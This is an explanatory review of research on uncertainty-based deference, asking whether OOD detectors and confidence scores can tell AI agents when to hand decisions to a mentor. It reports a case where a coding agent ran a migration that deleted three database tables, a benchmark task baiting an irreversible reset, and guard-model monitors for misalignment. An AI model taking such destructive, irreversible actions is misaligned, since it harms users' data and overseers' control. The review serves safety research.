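# Can uncertainty estimates tell frontier-scale AI models and agents when to defer?

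## What must an uncertainty estimate do to trigger deference?

Uncertainty-based deference is a proposal to make AI systems safer by having them act alone only when they have good grounds to, and otherwise hand the decision to a mentor, meaning a human or a more reliable system. Machine-learning researchers have long studied similar ideas, such as classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low. Language models now also work as agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps by running commands, editing files and changing databases. This makes deference more important, because some of an agent's mistakes cause irreversible damage. Deference can work only as well as the system estimates its own ignorance.

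In a test case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of how to approve or block agents' commands, a user tells a coding agent to run a database migration with the command `make migrate`. A migration adapts a database to a new version of the software, and `make` runs whatever commands a project file lists under "migrate". In this case, those commands also deleted three tables, and the database shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let the command through in its Auto Mode. The wording gave no sign of danger, since the command was exactly what the user had requested. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) builds whole tasks around such hazards, which the prompt doesn't mention. One task opens with the remark that the staging system looks corrupted, which is meant to tempt the agent into an irreversible reset.

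A fixed list of dangerous actions helps to some extent. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) includes instructions that require the agent to get confirmation before it deletes files, drops tables or overwrites uncommitted work, because an unwanted action can do far more harm than a pause. That works for `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, but it works for `make migrate` only if the agent already knows that the command will drop tables. Deferring when uncertain is supposed to cover dangers missing from the list.

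Before it runs the command, the agent may not know what the migrate entry contains. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data, knowledge or model capacity could remove; here, opening the file might be enough. The agent also can't know whether the server will lose power halfway through. That is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome and which no further learning removes. The distinction matters for deferral because a colleague who wrote the migrate entry can explain what it does but can't foresee the power cut. (A human may still want a say before a gamble with known odds, but that is a matter of who has authority over risks, and a trigger built on epistemic uncertainty won't catch such cases.) In real systems the distinction is less clear, because it depends on what the system can find out. A disk failure that looks like chance to an agent with only a terminal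 may be expected by an engineer who has read the error logs. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) stress that part of an agent's uncertainty comes from noisy tools and changing environments, and that looking inside the model can't reveal it.

### The threshold rule

A trigger turns the uncertainty estimate into a decision. Let x be the agent's situation (the request, the files, and the history so far) and u(x) the uncertainty score for x. The agent defers when u(x) > t, where t is a threshold someone has to choose, and acts otherwise.

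Whether any threshold can work depends on how well the score ranks cases. Researchers usually measure this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure from past cases has a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, while an AUROC of 1 means that every failure scores higher than every success, so some threshold separates them cleanly. Only the order of the scores matters, so squaring every score between 0 and 1 would not change the AUROC.

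Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. If a score claims to be a probability of failure, it is calibrated when about one in five of the cases with a score of 0.2 do fail, and likewise for every other value. Good ranking and good calibration can come apart completely. Suppose an agent considers ten commands, two of which would destroy data, and suppose there are two candidate scores:

| | The two destructive commands | The eight harmless commands | AUROC | Calibrated? |
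|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 | no |
| Score B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 | yes |

With score A, any threshold between 0.01 and 0.02 stops both destructive commands and nothing else. But the scores are far too low as probabilities for the destructive commands, which are rated at 2 per cent and destroy data every time. If an operator read the scores as probabilities and set the threshold at 5 per cent, the agent would never defer. Score B is perfectly calibrated, because two in ten of the commands rated at 0.20 are destructive. But it is useless as a trigger because the agent defers on all ten commands or on none.

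Developers can repair score A if they have enough past cases with known outcomes, by mapping each score to the frequency of failure they observed. They can't repair score B this way because it doesn't distinguish one command from another, so ranking is the more basic requirement. The repair to score A works only if future cases resemble the past ones, and deference is needed largely for cases that don't.

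Papers also differ in what they mean by "calibrated". Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, expect a calibrated agent's higher-reward runs to have lower uncertainty on average. This condition concerns only how the scores are ordered, so a score can meet it without matching any observed frequency.

Calibration helps a developer choose the threshold t. Suppose losing the data does harm H, consulting the mentor does harm c, and the mentor always prevents the loss. Deferring then does less expected harm whenever u(x) · H > c, so t should be c/H. If the loss is a thousand times as bad as the interruption, t is 0.001. The score must therefore be accurate at probabilities near one in a thousand, where a developer needs many thousands of past cases to see more than a handful of failures. Without calibration, the developer picks t from earlier runs (for example,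 the value that only 5 per cent of successful runs exceeded) and hopes that scores on new tasks fall in the same range. AUROC is little help in choosing t because it averages over all thresholds and doesn't account for how rare failures are, which largely determines the number of false alarms for each real one.

### What the theory of mentor deference requires

Some proofs show that deference can keep idealized agents safe. The assumptions in these proofs come close to specifying what an uncertainty estimate must do.

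Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) addresses the problem that designers cannot list every bad outcome in advance. It describes an agent that learns from reward and can defer to a mentor. The agent has a countable set of world-models, which are candidate accounts of how the world responds to actions, and it updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule. At every step, it takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95 per cent, and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. Before acting, it randomly samples one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and computes the expected reward the mentor would get in that world. If this exceeds the agent's worst-case expected reward by more than a random positive margin, the mentor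 chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's highest worst-case expected reward is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. Their safety result concerns events that have never happened before. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause such an event is at least 1 − (1 − β)/(c · w), where w is the prior probability of the true world-model and c is a positive constant that depends on the event. This bound approaches 1 as β approaches 1.

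For any event, the proof constructs a twin of the true world-model that behaves identically until the event occurs and gives zero reward forever after. Until then, no observation can count against the twin, so its probability relative to the true model never drops (the constant c is this ratio). With β high enough, the twin stays among the models the agent considers, and any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or defers. Nobody has to describe the event beforehand. The agent would avoid dropping three tables simply because no table had ever been dropped. This protection lapses after the first occurrence. Once the mentor has dropped a table for a good reason, only narrower events, such as dropping one without a backup, are still unprecedented.

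The result assumes that the true world and the mentor's policy are both among the agent's candidates, that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum, and that a program can check for the event within the computing limits that define the class of world-models. It implies safety only if the mentor can also be trusted not to cause the catastrophe. The rewards and the mentor can be arranged in the set-up, but a neural network would have to provide the belief over rival world-models, including those that fit all the data equally well and predict disaster from an untried action. This is hard because ordinary training ends in a single set of weights and does nothing to preserve such rivals. Cohen and Hutter concede that their agent is tractable only for very simple model classes.

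Imitating a careful human may not be a substitute for deferring when uncertain. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examined a common safeguard in which developers train a language model for reward but penalize it for straying from a base model that predicts what people do. In a novel situation, even an ideal Bayesian predictor gives some probability to many actions that the people in its data would never take, because it cannot rule them out. A reward-seeking agent can then choose those actions for a small penalty, and the paper's bound on that penalty does not depend directly on the amount of training data. Uncertainty that only affects the predicted probabilities can therefore weaken the safeguard, so it needs to trigger a response, such as asking for help. Cohen and colleagues propose a base policy that asks for help when uncertain, but they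 note that it is also intractable, so there is no way yet to test it in practice.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, used distance instead of Bayesian inference. At each of T steps, their agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who then shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. The agent never observes payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus its own. The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero as T grows.

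In general, no algorithm can reliably avoid catastrophe while asking for help on only a vanishing share of steps. The proof divides the range of inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer in one section carries no information about the next. If the agent asks that rarely, an adversary can choose the number of sections so that most of them never get a question. In those sections the agent can only guess, and the small risks compound until catastrophe is nearly certain, even though the mentor never fails. The mentor's behaviour must therefore be learnable as well as safe.

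The positive result adds assumptions that make it so. The main one is local generalization. Let m(x) be the mentor's action on input x and μ(x, a) the chance that action a avoids catastrophe there. Then for some constant L and all inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation must be almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in the current one. The mentor must follow one fixed policy throughout, and the agent must know a class of policies that contains it. That class must not be too rich. It can have finite VC dimension, a standard measure of a class's ability to fit arbitrary patterns, if the inputs are not too concentrated on a few points. Otherwise, it must have finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that works even when an adversary picks the inputs.

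Under these conditions, the algorithm can use a standard learning method called Hedge, which weights candidate policies by how well they have matched the mentor's answers and proposes an action. The agent takes that action unless the current input is too far from every stored example in which the mentor took it, in which case the agent asks the mentor. This is the threshold rule with nearest-neighbour distance as u(x). Learning keeps the number of mistakes down, and the distance check limits how bad each one can be.

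The guarantee weakens badly as inputs gain dimensions. With n dimensions, and ignoring logarithms, the bound on regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the bound on questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Even with ten dimensions, far fewer than the thousands in a large language model's internal representations, halving the bound on regret takes a run about two million times as long, and a run a thousand times as long raises the bound on questions about 850-fold.

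Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to environments where actions affect later situations, sometimes irreversibly, and where the agent must earn reward as well as avoid disaster. They acknowledge that their algorithm must compute distances between situations perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem. Their agent also starts with no data and learns only by asking for help. Initial data could improve the bounds considerably, which is somewhat encouraging for pretrained models.

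The network supplies the representation in which distance is measured. A user might ask for `make migrate` in two projects, one with a harmless project file and the other with a file that deletes tables. The requests are worded identically, but local generalization can hold only if the representation places the two situations far apart, which requires it to encode what the command will do. Plaut and colleagues accept this point with a medical example. If the risk of cancer jumped abruptly at a spot size of 3 mm, then a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot would not really be similar, and a good encoding would have to separate them. They reply that the agent doesn't need the encoding itself, only the ability to notice that a situation is unfamiliar, which is a smaller requirement but still most of the problem for a language model.

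### Three kinds of estimate

The method that follows most directly from this theory measures an input's distance from familiar inputs. Researchers feed the input to a trained network and measure how far the resulting activations lie from those of a reference distribution, the set of inputs that counts as familiar. Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how widely the familiar data vary in each direction, is one common measure. An input unlike the reference distribution is called out-of-distribution, or OOD. In their survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) distinguish detecting such inputs from misclassification detection, which means detecting wrong outputs on familiar inputs. A deferring agent needs both, because it can get a migration wrong even after running it many times in familiar surroundings.

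Ensemble disagreement is closer to the Bayesian theory. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) defines a set of policies that an imitator must treat as plausible models of its demonstrator. A policy belongs to the set if its probability is at least α times the summed probability of all policies at least as likely as itself. An ensemble is a small approximation of such a set. Developers train several models that all fit the data and compare their outputs on a new input. If every member puts the chance that a command is safe at 50 per cent, the doubt looks aleatoric. If half assign 99 per cent and the other half 1 per cent, the average is still 50, but the data don't determine the answer and the doubt is epistemic. One measure of this disagreement is spread, the average loss of the members minus the loss of their pooled prediction. The method depends on the members differing on inputs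 the data don't cover, because the score stays low if they all make the same mistake.

Signals from a single model are the easiest to try. They include the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, the consistency of its answers over repeated attempts, the confidence it states when asked, and the output of a probe, a small classifier trained on its activations. Oh and colleagues compare the first three. Word probabilities require no extra computation, but many frontier models do not expose them. They also mix the two sorts of uncertainty, since a model with several equally good phrasings will spread its probability across them. Repeated attempts require a prohibitive amount of computation in long runs. Stated confidence requires little computation and is always available, but it lacks a theoretical basis. Oh and colleagues tested word probabilities and stated confidence on τ²-bench,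 a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, neither still a leading model. AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones lay between 0.47 and 0.69, from slightly worse than chance to modestly useful.

These scores measure novelty, disagreement, or hesitation rather than error itself, and only experiments can settle whether those go together with mistakes. Even a score that predicts mistakes well may be a poor reason to stop. Lin and colleagues argue that the key issue is whether changing course at this point would change the outcome, a quantity they call intervention advantage. Suppose the trigger fires on `make migrate` and the agent asks its user for permission. The user typed that command a minute ago and will probably say yes. In *Shall We Approve?* the approver also had a short report of the command's effects, which showed the database shrinking, and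 blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script. An uncertainty estimate should therefore be tested both on whether it rises when the system is about to err and on whether deferring at that moment leads to a better result than acting would have, because passing one test does not guarantee passing the other.

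## Does large-scale pretraining make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect?

Large-scale pretraining does make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect on the usual tests. Developers train a pretrained network on a large general dataset before adapting it to a particular task. Detectors that use the activations of such a network distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs much better than detectors that use a network trained from scratch, and larger pretrained models tend to do better than smaller ones. But these tests are easier than what an agent must do to decide when to defer, and the most direct ones include language models only up to 4 billion parameters, far below frontier size.

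### The standard test

To test a detector, researchers fit it to training examples from one dataset, which serves as the reference distribution. They then use it to score a mixture of held-out examples from that dataset and examples from a second dataset. In the basic version, the detector gets no examples from the second dataset before the test. Every example from the second dataset counts as OOD, and researchers don't check whether the model would get it wrong. The AUROC here therefore measures how well the scores separate the two datasets, rather than failures from successes.

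How hard it is to detect unfamiliar inputs depends on the pair of datasets. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) describes two tests that use CIFAR-100 as the reference. CIFAR-100 contains 60,000 tiny photographs in 100 classes, including fish, flowers and household devices. In the easy test, known as far-OOD, the OOD images are photographs of house numbers from SVHN, and by 2021 several methods had an AUROC close to 0.99. In the hard test, known as near-OOD, the OOD images come from CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include cats, frogs and trucks, and the best published AUROC was about 0.85. Fort and colleagues also took the hard test themselves and estimated human performance at about 0.96.

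### Mahalanobis distance step by step

The simplest detector measures a classifier's confidence by its highest class probability and treats inputs with lower confidence as more suspicious. Mahalanobis distance is computed from the network's activations instead, so it doesn't need a classifier.

First, run every reference example through the network, record the activations at one layer as a vector z, and average these vectors to get the mean μ. Next, compute the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies across the reference examples and how each pair varies together. Then score a new input by its squared distance from the mean, adjusted for that variation:

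S(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

The inverse of Σ shrinks differences in directions where the reference data vary a lot and enlarges them in directions where the data hardly vary.

Suppose a network has only two activations, and four reference inputs produce (0, 1), (1, 0), (3, 4) and (4, 3). The mean is (2, 2). Each activation has a variance of 2.5, and their covariance is 2 because they tend to rise and fall together. For an input whose activations differ from the mean by a and b, the formula becomes

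S = (2.5a² − 4ab + 2.5b²) / 2.25.

All four reference inputs score 2. A new input at (4, 4) scores about 1.8, so it looks familiar. One at (4, 0) is equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but it scores 16 because one activation is high while the other is low, which never happens in the reference data.

If the reference data have class labels, researchers often compute a mean for each class and one shared covariance matrix, then use the distance to the nearest class mean. Fort and colleagues used this version.

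### What pretraining changed

*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) argued that pretraining improves image classifiers in ways that accuracy does not measure. Some researchers had doubted that pretraining was worthwhile, because classifiers trained from scratch for long enough could reach similar accuracy. The paper compared classifiers with and without pretraining on a low-resolution version of ImageNet, a labelled image collection with 1,000 classes, and used their confidence to detect textures, scenes, random noise and other OOD images. Pretraining raised the average AUROC from 0.694 to 0.831 with CIFAR-100 as the reference, from 0.915 to 0.945 with CIFAR-10, and only from 0.718 to 0.739 with Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The last gain may be small because the pretraining data for that test excluded those 200 classes,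 although removing classes related to CIFAR-10 made little difference in the paper's experiments on other kinds of robustness.

The following year, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, found a larger effect in text. They trained models to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then mixed in text from five other sources. Models without pretraining had average AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.73, while the pretrained models averaged between 0.83 and 0.89. One model without pretraining, which only counted words, scored 0.17 on newsgroup posts, far worse than chance, because it was more confident about posts on motorcycles and computer hardware than about film reviews.

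Model size, however, made almost no difference. BERT Large, with about three times as many parameters as BERT Base, had an AUROC of 0.884, against 0.881 for BERT Base. Even with these AUROCs, false alarms were common. A threshold that caught 95 per cent of the foreign texts also flagged 33 per cent of ordinary reviews with BERT Base, and 43 per cent with RoBERTa, which had the highest AUROC. An agent that deferred on a third of its routine work would ask too much of its mentor.

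Fort and colleagues then tried the hard image test. They took a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, and fine-tuned it (continued its training) on CIFAR-100. With Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images rose from 0.85, the previous best, to 0.96, which matched their estimate of human performance. The type of network also mattered. A pretrained ResNet, an older design, reached only 0.82. A larger ResNet reached 0.90, while a plain Vision Transformer reached 0.955 despite classifying CIFAR-100 slightly less accurately.

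Fort and colleagues found a smaller gain with DNA. In this benchmark, a classifier learns ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and must flag sequences from 60 classes discovered after 2016. The task is realistic, since 60 to 80 per cent of the sequences in a real sample can come from unknown classes. They pretrained a transformer to fill in hidden letters of the sequences, and the best AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.77. The model also detected new bacteria more easily the more they differed genetically from the known ones. Mahalanobis distance had shown no such pattern with the older network. But this was a small model pretrained on the benchmark's own sequences, so the result is stronger evidence for pretraining in general than for large-scale pretraining.

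Detection improved further when Fort and colleagues trained a small classifier on the fine-tuned network's activations, with a few labelled CIFAR-10 images as known outliers. One image per class raised the AUROC to 0.987, and ten raised it to 0.995. In the DNA test, ten examples per class raised the AUROC to about 0.86.

A developer could train a model to detect known dangers by giving it examples of them, but the model may not detect other kinds. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then put bottles and cans in the "anything else" class, but it could not reliably put hamsters and mice there, because they are more like porcupines than like cups.

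### Fine-tuning can help or hurt

Fort and colleagues fine-tuned their image models on the reference data before measuring distances. This is inconvenient for a developer who wants one general model, since every new task would need its own fine-tuned copy. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) tested whether language models need this step, using the base version of RoBERTa.

When the unfamiliar texts came from a different domain, fine-tuning made detection worse. With newsgroup posts as the reference and sentence pairs from a reasoning test as the unfamiliar texts, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 1.000 on the original model and at most 0.956 on the fine-tuned ones. The AUROC kept falling with more training, from 0.955 after one pass through the data to 0.919 after ten under one fine-tuning method.

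The result reversed when Uppaal and colleagues split a single news dataset by topic, using some topics as the reference and the rest as OOD. The AUROC was 0.550 on the original model, barely better than chance, and 0.877 after fine-tuning. A detector based on the distance to nearby reference examples scored 0.816 on the original model and 0.925 after fine-tuning.

The arrangement of the activations explains both results. After pretraining, all the newsgroup posts are in one cluster, far from other kinds of text. Fine-tuning the model to distinguish topics splits that cluster by topic, and other kinds of text then fall between the new clusters. In the news test, familiar and unfamiliar items share a cluster until fine-tuning separates the topics.

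The news test is closer to an agent's problem because the harmless and the destructive `make migrate` projects belong to the same domain. Near-perfect detection of domain changes is therefore weak evidence that a detector could tell the two projects apart. The effect of an agent's own training on detection is also unclear, because developers train agents heavily on instructions and rewards after pretraining, while Uppaal and colleagues fine-tuned only to classify and model the reference texts.

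### Larger frozen models

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) provide the most direct evidence on scale in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They studied 59 pairings of a pretrained model with a detection task, 51 with images and 8 with text. In each, they kept the model's weights frozen and fitted detectors to its activations on unlabelled reference examples.

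They compared two detectors, ReSCOPED and Mahalanobis distance with a single mean for all the reference data. ReSCOPED trains a small diffusion model, with about 8 million parameters, to estimate how the density of the reference data changes around any point. It then divides the squared slope of the log density by its curvature and checks how unusual the result is. If the reference data follow a d-dimensional standard normal distribution, this ratio is ‖z‖²/d at a point z. When d is large, the ratio is close to 1 for nearly all the reference data. It is 0 at the exact centre and large far outside. The typical value can differ for real data, but ReSCOPED can capture local structure that a single mean and covariance miss.

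On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, ReSCOPED had an AUROC of 0.943 with the large version of DINOv3, an image model that Meta trained without labels. This is close to the 0.96 that Fort and colleagues achieved by fine-tuning. Barkley and colleagues also ran both detectors on several sizes of DINOv3 and of Qwen3, a family of language models from Alibaba. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC for the smallest, middle and largest model, in that order.

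| Reference data against OOD data | Models | Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | DINOv3 small, base, large | 0.864, 0.923, 0.970 | 0.864, 0.919, 0.969 |
| 200 ImageNet classes against similar images from other classes (average of two sets) | DINOv3 small, base, large | 0.707, 0.797, 0.887 | 0.614, 0.834, 0.882 |
| Requests to a virtual assistant against requests outside its scope | Qwen3 0.6, 1.7, 4 billion | 0.856, 0.867, 0.903 | 0.856, 0.861, 0.900 |
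| Film reviews against other texts | Qwen3 0.6, 1.7, 4 billion | 0.939, 0.934, 0.951 | 0.764, 0.876, 0.949 |

The largest model did best in every row, and the difference between the detectors almost disappeared in the rows where it had been large. In the ImageNet test, the difference fell from 0.093 to 0.005 while both detectors still scored well below 1, so they didn't converge just because they reached the maximum score. Developers may therefore need only a mean and a covariance matrix to detect unfamiliar inputs. Even ReSCOPED added only about 5.4 milliseconds per request with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, and it can run before the model starts writing its answer.

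The trend has exceptions. With CIFAR-10 as the reference and house numbers as the OOD images, the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.997 to 0.983 as the size of DINOv3 increased. On film reviews, BERT, a model from 2018, reached 0.965 with Mahalanobis distance and beat all three sizes of Qwen3. Newer models were not always better either. With CIFAR-10 as the reference and CIFAR-100 as the OOD images, the base version of DINOv2 reached 0.952, while the DINOv3 model of the same size reached 0.923. Three sizes per family are also too few to predict results for models many times larger.

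### Why better representations help

A detector can only measure differences that the network encodes. Li and colleagues trained a small network to recognize aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could detect dogs as out-of-distribution. Its AUROC was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The network could classify its three classes without learning any features that separate dogs from cats, so it represented dogs much like cats. A network pretrained on thousands of classes, or on predicting text from many kinds of sources, has to learn many more distinctions, and some of them are likely to distinguish a new input from familiar ones.

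The amount of data alone doesn't explain the gain. Hendrycks and colleagues noted in 2020 that GloVe, a set of word vectors, was trained on about 840 billion tokens of text, while BERT was pretrained on only about 3 billion. Detectors built on BERT were still much better. The training task seems to matter too.

Even when the network encodes the right difference, irrelevant differences can obscure it. In the two-activation example, the input at (4, 0) scored 16, while familiar inputs averaged 2. Now suppose that the layer used for detection has 2,560 activations, as it does in Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter version, and that the input is unusual only in the original two. If the activations follow a normal distribution, familiar inputs will average 2,560, with a standard deviation of about 72. The unusual input will score only 14 points higher on average, so the AUROC drops to about 0.55.

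To be detectable, an unfamiliar input therefore has to move a long way in a few directions or a moderate way in many. Barkley and colleagues found that as DINOv3 grew, unfamiliar images moved further from the centre of the reference data, even though the familiar images also spread out. This would also explain why the elaborate detector lost its advantage, since a rough outline of the familiar region is enough once unfamiliar inputs lie far outside it.

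Li and colleagues measured how much the irrelevant directions hurt detection. When they reduced the activations to the number of directions that worked best for each pair of datasets, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 0.10 on average. But directions chosen for one kind of OOD image made other kinds harder to detect. In deployment, nobody can choose the directions this way, because nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

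### Where the gains run out

Scale may not remove the remaining errors. Li and colleagues estimated a ceiling for detection by training a linear classifier on activations from both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets, although a real detector wouldn't have the out-of-distribution examples. They treated the gap between this classifier's AUROC and 1 as error that no detector using the same activations could remove. In a near-OOD test on ImageNet, the gap shrank very slowly across twelve models and still exceeded 0.05 for the largest version of DINOv2. The real detectors fell well below the ceiling. They call this error "irreducible", which is too strong because a linear classifier only approximates the best possible detector. But the slow progress is still a reason to doubt that larger models alone will solve near-OOD detection.

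Their broader objection is that distance in a network's activations doesn't measure whether an input comes from another distribution. This matters less for deference, because there unfamiliarity is only a clue that the model is likely to be wrong.

More accurate models aren't always better at detection either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 versions of one image network, each trained differently, using 21 detectors. The average AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to the level of the standard training recipe, about 76 per cent, then declined slightly as newer recipes pushed accuracy higher. The decline was weak (a rank correlation of −0.08) and varied a lot between detectors. Some of the newer recipes compress the activations, which makes familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. All 56 networks had the same architecture, so this isn't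 evidence that size harms detection. But a developer who changes the training recipe to gain accuracy could lose some ability to detect unfamiliar inputs.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) is closer to language model safety. It tests guard models, which are trained to flag misaligned behaviour, in settings absent from their training data. These models also improved consistently with size, both alone and combined with an OOD detector. The best combination built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched or beat a guard model 20 times as large that had no OOD detector. More varied training data helped the guard models in some new settings but not reliably. These results measure how many failures the whole monitor caught, so they don't show how much the OOD detector itself improved with scale.

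The tests of detection itself use narrow reference distributions: film reviews, requests that a virtual assistant can handle, or small photographs of certain objects. A general-purpose agent's work has no such limits, and an input missing from a developer's reference set may still resemble something in the pretraining data. The unfamiliar inputs in these tests also differ from the reference inputs mostly in topic, source or object class, not in what an action would do.

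Long tasks add a practical problem because Barkley and colleagues averaged each text's activations over all its tokens. In an agent's history of 20,000 tokens, a 20-token line that drops three database tables would contribute only a thousandth of that average. Later activations might carry some trace of the line, but results from a detector fitted to short requests and reviews are little evidence that the trace would be strong enough to trigger deference.

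## What does "out-of-distribution" mean for a model trained on much of the web?

"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) only has meaning relative to a reference distribution. A benchmark comes with one, but the developer of a general agent has to choose one, and a request that is familiar under one choice can be unfamiliar under another. Researchers also use the term loosely. *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not* (Farquhar and Gal, 2022) distinguishes four types of OOD data and warns that people may mistake progress in limited cases for general progress.

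### One request, four reference distributions

Suppose a bicycle shop uses a coding agent to maintain its website. Before launch, the developer tested the agent on 300 requests, all about page layout. Since then, staff have asked it 40 times to run `make migrate` on the live customer database. None of those runs caused trouble, and now staff are asking for another.

| Reference distribution | What it contains | Is the request familiar? |
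|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Much of the public web, including code, manuals and forums | Almost certainly, because migrations are a routine topic |
| Post-training data (demonstrations and graded tasks that developers use after pretraining) | Coding tasks, probably in disposable test environments | In part, because live customer databases may be missing |
| The task's own examples | 300 requests about page layout | No |
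| Past deployment traffic | 40 identical requests | Yes |

These answers are compatible. The pretraining data are relevant to whether the model could have learned about migrations at all, and the 300 examples are relevant to whether the developer ever checked how it handles them. But suppose a colleague edited the project file last night, and the command now deletes three tables. The request still matches the 40 earlier ones word for word, so comparing it with them is the most misleading test, even though they are the reference distribution closest to the agent's daily work.

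The usual definition also doesn't depend on how well the model handles an input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guerin et al., 2022) describes the perfect detector as one that outputs 0 for every input from the same distribution as the training data and 1 for every other input. Given a new kind of request, this detector would output 1 whether the agent handled it flawlessly or ruined the database.

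A mistake in the reference set can reverse a result. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026), an independent researcher, describes a detector that was supposed to flag office memos among other documents but had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than chance. The reference set turned out to contain memos, so the detector had correctly rated them as familiar. When Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and the reference set and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. In 20 tests with image classifiers, the signs of this mistake appeared 18 times when the supposedly unfamiliar class was in the reference set, and never when Balachandran removed it.

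### Is anything new to a model trained on the web?

If the pretraining data are the reference distribution, "out-of-distribution" seems to lose its meaning. The data are so vast that almost any topic has appeared in them, and outsiders often can't check. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about vision-language models, which take both images and text. Developers of most leading models don't release the training data, and the categories in such data are open-ended, so nobody can verify that a test's categories are "unseen".

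When training data are public, it is easy to find overlap with tests meant to be unfamiliar. CLIP is an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, and researchers have trained open versions of it on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. ImageNet-Sketch is a test set of sketches meant to be unlike the photographs in ImageNet. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1 per cent of these sketches had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04 per cent in ImageNet's training set.

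However, almost all long prompts are new as exact strings. A training set of 20 trillion tokens can contain at most 20 trillion different 50-token strings. Writers have far more than two natural choices for each token, but even two would allow about 1,100 trillion such strings, more than 50 times as many as the training set could contain.

So nearly every input is a new string on a familiar topic. Database migrations are familiar, but the shop's request to migrate this particular database with a script that someone changed last night is not. Plaut and colleagues' condition of local generalization suggests that a description is detailed enough if the same action is safe in every situation that fits it. "A database migration" is too broad because some migrations delete data, while the exact wording is too specific because rephrasing the request politely doesn't change which actions are safe.

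In practice, the network's activations determine the level of description, and they can reflect differences much finer than topic. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (Vargas, Tsou and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of tweets that look alike. One contained 1.6 million tweets that had included emoticons, and the other contained 359 tweets about chosen subjects. In five of six language models, a plot of the two main directions of variation in the activations visibly separated the sets, though the paper reports no formal test.

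The difference between the two sets hardly affected GPT-2's ability to tell positive tweets from negative ones. After fine-tuning on 20,000 of the emoticon tweets, GPT-2 correctly classified 84.1 per cent of the other set. A simple classifier on the original GPT-2's activations, trained on 300 tweets from that set, correctly classified 86.3 per cent of the remaining 59. A trigger that fired on this difference would mostly have interrupted the mentor over tweets the model classified correctly.

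### How much does CLIP depend on familiar images?

Models tend to perform better on inputs that resemble their training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the similarity of two images by the cosine between their CLIP activations, which is 1 when the activations point in the same direction. CLIP classified 35 per cent of sketches correctly when the most similar training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69 per cent when the training data contained a duplicate.

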